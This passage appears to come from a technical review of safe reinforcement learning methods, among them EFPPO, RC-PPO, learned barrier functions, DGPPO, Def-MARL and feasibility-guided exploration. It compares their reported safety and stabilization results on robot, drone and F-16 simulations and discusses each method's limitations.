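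The methods performed differently on the harder tests. In one, the *hopper*, a one-legged robot with 12 state variables, had to bring its torso into a narrow interval and keep it there without dropping too low or tilting too far. The usual hopper task is to hop forward indefinitely, but here the robot had to stop, and from some starting positions it had to hop backwards.

The F-16 had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground while staying in a corridor 400 feet wide with a ceiling at 1,000 feet. It also had to keep its pitch and its angles to the airflow within the range where the model is accurate. Sixteen of the model's 17 state variables describe the aircraft, and the last is a flag that So and Fan added to stop the simulation when the aircraft leaves this range.

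| Method | Hopper: safe | Hopper: stabilized | F-16: safe | F-16: stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty 0 | 0.000 | 0.893 | 0.000 | 0.917 |
| PPO, penalty 1 | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| PPO, penalty 10 | 0.037 | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| CPPO | 0.724 | 0.087 | 0.827 | 0.012 |
| EFPPO | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.843 |

On the F-16, So and Fan report that EFPPO's stabilize rate was 70 times CPPO's, at 0.843 against 0.012. CPPO was about as safe as EFPPO but almost never settled at the target altitude. EFPPO's stabilize rate was only about 14 per cent higher than that of PPO with a penalty of 1, though its safety rate was also 17 percentage points higher. The "ten-fold" gain in the paper's abstract is close to EFPPO's 9.7-fold gain over CPPO on the hopper.

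So and Fan count safe and stabilized runs separately. A run is safe if it never violates a constraint, and stabilized if it reaches the goal and stays there for the last 50 steps, or two and a half seconds for the F-16. PPO without a penalty stabilized 92 per cent of its F-16 flights but violated a constraint in every one. The share of flights that were both safe and stabilized is not reported, but the two rates imply that on the F-16 it lies between 66.6 and 82.3 per cent for EFPPO, and between 39.9 and 65.7 per cent for PPO with a penalty of 1. EFPPO therefore has the higher share even in the least favourable case, and the same is true on the hopper.

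A better-chosen penalty might narrow the gap. So and Fan tried only three penalty values, and the results changed drastically between 1 and 10, which they suspect is because the larger costs destabilized training. They also give a single figure for each method, without showing how much it varies between training runs.

Some of the flights that EFPPO failed to keep safe, at a safety rate of 0.823, may have been impossible to save. Because the F-16's control-invariant set is unknown, So and Fan could not sample from it and instead drew starting states from a rough box, which may include states from which a crash is certain. With the budget fixed at 1.8, EFPPO kept 85.6 per cent of flights safe but stabilized only 2.2 per cent. At least 85.6 per cent of the starting states were therefore survivable, and the full method lost some flights it could have saved. So and Fan attribute this to small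 errors in the network that predicts the budget. More recent work by So and colleagues estimates during training which starting conditions are feasible.

EFPPO scored 0.792 for safety and 0.837 for stability on the F-16 with the budget fixed at zero, so most of its advantage over PPO on that task did not depend on choosing a budget for each state. The choice mattered more in the hopper runs that So and Fan illustrate. The robot moved too aggressively and toppled with a budget of 0, while with 2.8 it stayed upright but hopped slowly and overshot the goal. It reached the goal safely with a budget of 0.75. In theory a budget of 0 should have worked, since the lowest-cost path to the goal is also safe, but the larger budget compensated for imperfections in the learned policy.

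### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

EFPPO's cost has to be zero in the goal region, so it cannot also represent fuel, which an aircraft burns even in level flight. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) returns to the reach-avoid problem and adds a separate cost to minimize on the way to the goal. Its method, RC-PPO (reach constrained PPO), extends the state with the remaining budget and a flag that records whether the system has ever been unsafe. The system succeeds if it reaches the goal without ever having been unsafe and with a remaining budget of at least zero. Like EFPPO, RC-PPO trains over a range of budgets and then finds the smallest sufficient one.

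In simulation, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57 per cent lower cost. One task was to fly the F-16 model to a goal in the east. In another, a quadrotor flew between buildings in a wind field. RC-PPO's quadrotor first moved downwind, which got it to the goal sooner and with less energy.

The usual alternative is to reward reaching the goal and subtract a weighted cost. To check whether poor weights explained the difference, So and colleagues trained PPO with dozens of weight combinations, and RC-PPO beat the best trade-offs any of them achieved. They also constructed a small example in which no weight or cost threshold produces the lowest-cost policy. This is less convincing, because their reward is twice as high for the higher-cost of two goals reachable from the same state. If every goal gives a reward of 20, a weight of 0.5 on the cost does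 produce the lowest-cost policy.

RC-PPO shares EFPPO's assumption that nothing random affects the next state. This rules out *domain randomization*, the common practice of varying the simulator's physics during training so that a controller can cope with a real machine. When So and colleagues added strong random noise to a pendulum's controls, RC-PPO still reached the goal every time, but a cost measure rose from 35.3 to 132.9. The same measure rose from 97.7 to 150.2 for PPO with a low fixed weight on cost, so RC-PPO lost most of its lead.

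Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extend the problem to random environments. Their policy must reach the goal safely with at least a chosen probability *p*. Where it can do so, it minimizes the expected cost, and elsewhere it tries to raise the probability. They prove that a learned value function gives a lower bound on this probability, but discounting puts the bound far below the true value on long routes. With γ = 0.99, the bound is only 37 per cent for a policy that always arrives safely after 100 steps. They correct for this by dividing by an estimated factor, but acknowledge that the corrected figure is no longer a guaranteed bound.

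On the F-16 task without noise, their method reached the goal safely in 88.7 per cent of runs, compared with 74.0 per cent for RC-PPO after the same number of training iterations. With random noise in the actions of two simulated robots, it had lower costs and higher success rates than RC-PPO, even when RC-PPO trained for twice as long. *p* was 0.5 in these experiments. On the noisy hopper, raising *p* to 0.8 or more increased the cost sharply, but the robot reached the goal only slightly more often.

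## How the learned policies compare with certified controllers

Neither DCRL nor EFPPO produces a certificate, but both compute closely related quantities. Fan's laboratory later used this relationship to train barrier functions.

### Density as a counterpart to the Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function proves stability by decreasing along every trajectory. In 2001 the control theorist Anders Rantzer found a dual condition that uses a density instead, and Qin and colleagues cite his work when they introduce state density. *Almost Global Stochastic Stability* restates the theorem for a system that moves according to $\dot x=f(x)$ and has its goal at the origin. Suppose there is a smooth function *D*, never negative, whose integral over all states more than a distance of 1 from the origin is finite, and which satisfies

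$$\nabla\cdot(fD)>0\quad\text{at almost every state.}$$

Then the system converges to the origin from almost every starting state.

*D* behaves like the density of a fluid that the system carries along. The inequality means more fluid leaves every small region than enters it, so the density can stay constant only if new fluid keeps appearing everywhere. Only a finite amount fits far from the origin, so the fluid must drain at the origin.

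For the stable one-dimensional system $\dot x=-x$, *D* = 1/*x*² is suitable because *fD* = −1/*x* has positive slope 1/*x*², and the integral of *D* from 1 to infinity is 1. No suitable *D* exists for the unstable system $\dot x=x$. The product *xD* would have to keep rising with *x*, so *D* would stay above some positive constant divided by *x*, which has an infinite integral.

Karabacak, Wisniewski and Leth (2016), in *On the Almost Global Stability of Invariant Sets*, proved a version for systems that move in discrete steps. Unlike earlier results of this kind, it does not assume that the state space is compact or that the goal attracts all nearby states.

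The density in DCRL obeys a similar balance, in which it equals the distribution of starting states plus γ times the density carried over from the previous step. But because of the discount, the density has a finite total under any policy, including one that circles forever, so a finite total does not prove stability or convergence. DCRL also estimates the density from sample runs, without checking an inequality at every state.

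Even a valid *D* would not guarantee an aircraft's safety. *Almost Global Stochastic Stability* warns that a trajectory can start close to the origin and travel far away before it converges, so the theorem would not rule out a path to the target altitude that passes below the ground.

### Total cost as a Lyapunov function

EFPPO has a closer link to certificates. In an appendix, So and Fan consider the undiscounted total cost *V*(*x*) that a fixed policy will incur from state *x*. Each step uses up the present cost, so

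$$V(x')=V(x)-l(x).$$

*V* therefore falls at every step outside the goal region, as a Lyapunov function should. So and Fan prove that *V* is a Lyapunov function on the set of states where it is finite, provided two conditions hold. Both use a function σ(*x*) that measures how far the state is from the goal. The present cost *l*(*x*) must be at least some increasing function of σ(*x*), so that no distant state has a low cost. *V*(*x*) must be at most another increasing function of σ(*x*), so that the system cannot accumulate a large cost from a state close to the goal. Both increasing functions are zero when σ is zero.

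The first condition forces σ to be zero wherever *l* is zero, and the second then forces *V* to be zero there too. The conditions therefore fail if the system passes through the goal region and leaves it, even if it later settles there.

The tasks that So and Fan test include such states. In their double-integrator test, the goal is any position between 0.65 and 0.85, at any velocity, and the acceleration is at most 1. An object at 0.75 that moves right at a speed of 0.6 needs a distance of at least 0.18 to stop, so it overshoots to at least 0.93 and has to come back. Its present cost is zero but its total cost is not, so the theorem does not show that *V* is a Lyapunov function here.

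The theorem also applies to the exact, undiscounted total cost, whereas EFPPO trains a network to approximate a discounted one. With γ = 0.97, the exact discounted total satisfies *V*(*x*′) = (*V*(*x*) − *l*(*x*))/0.97, which is lower than *V*(*x*) only if the current cost *l*(*x*) exceeds 3 per cent of the total. An object stuck outside the goal at a constant cost of 1 has a discounted total of about 33.3, which never falls. Near the goal, *l* is also so small that a slight approximation error can hide whether *V* is falling.

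The theorem also does not help to find a good policy. The set where *V* is finite may be tiny or even empty, as So and Fan note.

### Learned certificates on two small systems

Sometimes no action satisfies both a Lyapunov condition and a separate barrier condition, for example when a drone hovers against a wall and its goal is on the other side. As a baseline, So and Fan therefore used the 2021 control Lyapunov barrier function from Fan's group, which in principle avoids this conflict.

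Two controllers are built from the learned function. One solves a small optimization problem at each step, with the certificate's condition as a constraint. The other always applies the extreme action that makes the function decrease fastest. Another baseline, PPO-SIS, trains a policy together with a simpler safety certificate.

The first test system was the double integrator, with position and speed limited to 1. The second was a point that had to reach the centre of a circle without entering a wedge-shaped obstacle. So and Fan drew all starting states from the control-invariant sets, so perfect safety was possible.

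| Method | Double integrator: safe | Double integrator: stabilized | Circle: safe | Circle: stabilized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov-barrier, optimization | 0.96 | 0.180 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Lyapunov-barrier, fastest fall | 0.99 | 0.035 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO-SIS | 1.0 | 0.182 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| EFPPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The circle task is very easy, since the best action is always to head straight for the centre. Ordinary PPO without a penalty also scored 1.0 on both measures. Yet when the Lyapunov-barrier controllers started near the obstacle, they moved away from the goal because the learned function was distorted there.

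The first of So and Fan's two explanations is that training lacked samples from the whole control-invariant set. They supplied only a small region around the equilibrium points in the goal, which was more than the other methods received but not enough.

The second explanation is that training can lower the measured error by flattening *W*, without fixing the violations. Both sides of the condition $\dot W\le -aW$ scale with *W*. If a network violates the condition by 0.5 in some state, multiplying *W* by 0.01 reduces the measured violation to 0.005, but the condition still fails there. So and Fan observed that *W* became almost flat near the goal, which gives the controller little indication of which way to go.

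The first explanation limits what we can conclude from the comparison. So and Fan sampled the test states from the double integrator's control-invariant set, which means they knew the set, but they withheld it from training to match the situation on a complicated aircraft. The test therefore shows how badly the certificate method can do without the set, but not how well it would do with it.

The two Lyapunov-barrier controllers also ran only on these toy systems, so there is no direct comparison on the F-16. PPO-SIS did run on the hopper, where none of its runs stayed safe and 8.4 per cent stabilized. Fan and So suspect that its three-parameter certificate is too simple for complicated forbidden regions.

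### A policy's worst future as a barrier function

In their 2023 work on neural barrier functions, So and colleagues described another weakness of the usual training method. A function can satisfy every barrier condition and still certify no states. For example, adding a small positive constant to a suitable Lyapunov function makes it positive everywhere, so no state counts as safe, but the training error can remain zero. Designers prevent this by designating a safe set, but if they don't know the control-invariant set, they may choose one that is too large or needlessly small.

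So and colleagues avoid the choice by starting from a policy π and defining

$$B^\pi(x_0)=\sup_{t\ge0}h(x_t),$$

the worst value of *h* on the trajectory that π produces from *x*₀. *B* is at least as large as the present *h*, so it is positive in every unsafe state. It also never rises while the system follows π, because the part of the trajectory still to come only gets shorter. Wherever *B* is zero or negative, π therefore satisfies the barrier condition $\dot B\le -aB$ for any positive *a*. This extends the idea of building a barrier function from a fixed escape manoeuvre to any policy at all.

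For example, suppose π always brakes the object that must stay at *p* ≥ 0 with the full acceleration of 1. If the object approaches from *p* = 8 at a speed of 3, it travels 4.5 before stopping at *p* = 3.5, so its *B* is −3.5. In general, *B* is *v*²/2 − *p* while the object approaches. This certifies speeds up to √(2*p*), the highest speed at which the object can still stop in time. If π brakes at only 0.5, *B* becomes *v*² − *p* and certifies speeds only up to √*p*. Both functions are valid, but a better policy gives a larger safe set. At *p* = 8, the first policy certifies an approach speed of 4 and the second only about 2.8.

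The result also identifies a case in which stability and safety do not conflict. If a policy's exact total cost satisfies So and Fan's conditions and its worst future *h* is at most zero, the policy's own action meets both the Lyapunov condition for stability and the barrier condition for safety.

To learn *B*, So and colleagues run the policy and record the starting state, the worst *h* during the run and the final state. They then fit the network to the larger of the recorded worst *h* and the network's prediction for the final state. Any sufficiently large constant would also satisfy this rule, so they add a discount to rule out constants, then gradually remove the discount during training.

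The learned function then serves as a *safety filter*, which takes any controller's proposed action and changes it just enough to satisfy the barrier condition. If *B* is exact, the filter keeps at least as many starting states safe as the original policy did. This lets So and colleagues treat the filtered controller as a new policy, learn its barrier function, and repeat. They have no proof that this converges, but on a double integrator, two rounds recovered almost the whole control-invariant set.

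On a 16-variable F-16 model, they tested the filter against a controller that commanded a nose-first dive into the ground. In the two-dimensional slice of the state space that they plot, the filter kept the aircraft safe over a much larger region than the other filters did. In a simulation of two quadcopters that had to stay within communication range and avoid a faster obstacle, it left 90 per cent fewer unsafe states than the next best method. They also flew two real drones around Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

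### Training with the barrier condition

A filter is harder to use when the system moves in discrete steps and nobody knows its equations, because the filter cannot compute how an action will change *B*. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) instead train the policy to satisfy the barrier condition. Their method, DGPPO, controls teams of robots that sense only their neighbours, and learns the barrier function and the policy together.

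In discrete time, the condition they use is

$$B(x')\le(1-a)\,B(x),\qquad 0<a<1.$$

Fan and her coauthors set *a* to 0.3, so a state with *B* = −1 may lead to one with *B* as high as −0.7. With *a* = 0, *B* could never rise, and the tested policy was cautious and had a high cost. With *a* = 1.2, the formula would allow a move from −1 to 0.2, which is unsafe, and the tested policy was also unsafe. Between these values, the choice of *a* made little difference.

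Zhang and colleagues first show that a policy's worst future *h* is also a valid barrier function in discrete time. During training, DGPPO runs each policy twice, once with random actions to explore and once without randomness to learn *B*. It updates the policy to lower the task's cost where the sampled steps satisfy the barrier condition, and to reduce the violation where they don't. It counts only violations, because averaging over all states would let a wide margin in one state cancel a violation in another.

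The network for *B* can learn to give distant neighbours no weight, so that the value of *B* does not jump when a robot enters or leaves sensing range.

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven simulated tasks with three robots each. With one group of settings, it achieved the lowest cost among the methods whose safety rate was close to 100 per cent. Penalty and Lagrangian baselines were either safe or efficient, depending on the settings, and the best settings differed between tasks. In one task, using *h* itself instead of the learned *B* lowered the safety rate by about 15 per cent, which supports learning *B*. But the guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, which Zhang and colleagues concede is hard to achieve through learning.

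Another objection to filters is that they are short-sighted. A filter changes the current action as little as possible, even if a larger change now would avoid a deadlock later. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a filter need not limit final performance. It treats the filter as part of the environment during training, so the policy can learn to plan around the filter's corrections. If the filter is permissive enough, the best policy trained this way performs as well as the best safe policy. This answers the objection in principle, but such a filter is hard to build. It must allow the actions that the best safe policy needs, and a barrier function learned from a cautious policy may block some of them.

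### Margins for error and rare starting states

Two more recent methods from the laboratory are designed to make learned policies safer without a verified certificate. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces Def-MARL, which extends EFPPO's cost budget to teams. Each robot looks for the smallest budget at which its predicted worst *h* is at most zero. If the prediction is slightly too low, the robot picks too small a budget and takes too much risk.

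Def-MARL therefore adds a margin. Zhang and colleagues redefine *h* to be at least 0.5 in unsafe states and at most −0.5 in safe ones, and require its predicted worst value to be at most −ξ, where ξ can be as large as 0.5. In a task with three simulated robots, 93.4 per cent of the robots stayed safe with no margin, 96.5 per cent with ξ = 0.2, 98.6 per cent with 0.4 and 100 per cent with 0.5. The average cost rose by about a quarter, from 0.102 to 0.127. The margin evidently covers most of the network's errors on this task, but there is no bound on its errors on other tasks.

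Zhang and colleagues also flew Def-MARL on small Crazyflie quadcopters. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, with no drone assigned to a particular goal. Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. The baselines used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the system. The baseline in which each drone planned for itself succeeded in 62.5 per cent of the trials, and the one that planned for all the drones together succeeded in none.

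The central planner never succeeded, mostly because the task measured cost as the distance from each goal to the nearest drone, so the planner sent the closest drone ahead and left the others behind. When Zhang and colleagues assigned each drone a goal, it succeeded in 14 of 16 trials. The drones that planned separately already had assigned goals. Sixteen successes in 16 trials are also too few to establish a low failure rate, since a controller that fails 17 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 16. Neither baseline used a learned certificate, so the flights do not show how Def-MARL compares with a controller that does.

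A margin cannot help in situations that a policy rarely encountered in training. Ordinary training draws starting conditions at random, so a policy can perform well on average while failing in rare cases where a better policy would succeed. Feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), which So and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains more on these cases.

FGE learns to classify starting conditions as survivable or not. If the system is deterministic, one safe run shows that a policy can survive from that start, at least for the length of the run. A failure is weaker evidence, because a better policy might have succeeded. FGE therefore gives extra weight to known successes when it trains the classifier. It then combines ordinary random starts with starts not yet classified as survivable and starts that an earlier policy survived but the current one handles badly.

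In one task, a simulated hopper had to recover from starts above a small gap between two platforms. Partway through training, FGE was drawing a third of its samples from the gap, and by the end its policy could stay safe there. A competing method that also samples informative starts more often still failed. Across the simulated tasks, So and colleagues report over 50 per cent more coverage of the hard starting conditions than the best existing method. They count a start as survivable only if at least one tested method survived it, so the comparison leaves out starts that no method survived.

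FGE trains the system to avoid unsafe states, but not to reach a goal. Its estimate of which starting states are survivable resembles the information that Lyapunov-barrier training lacked on the double integrator, but the estimate comes from trial runs and is not proven for untested states. FGE also depends on deterministic behaviour. In gusty wind, one safe flight might be luck, and the classifier would then learn to label a dangerous start as survivable.
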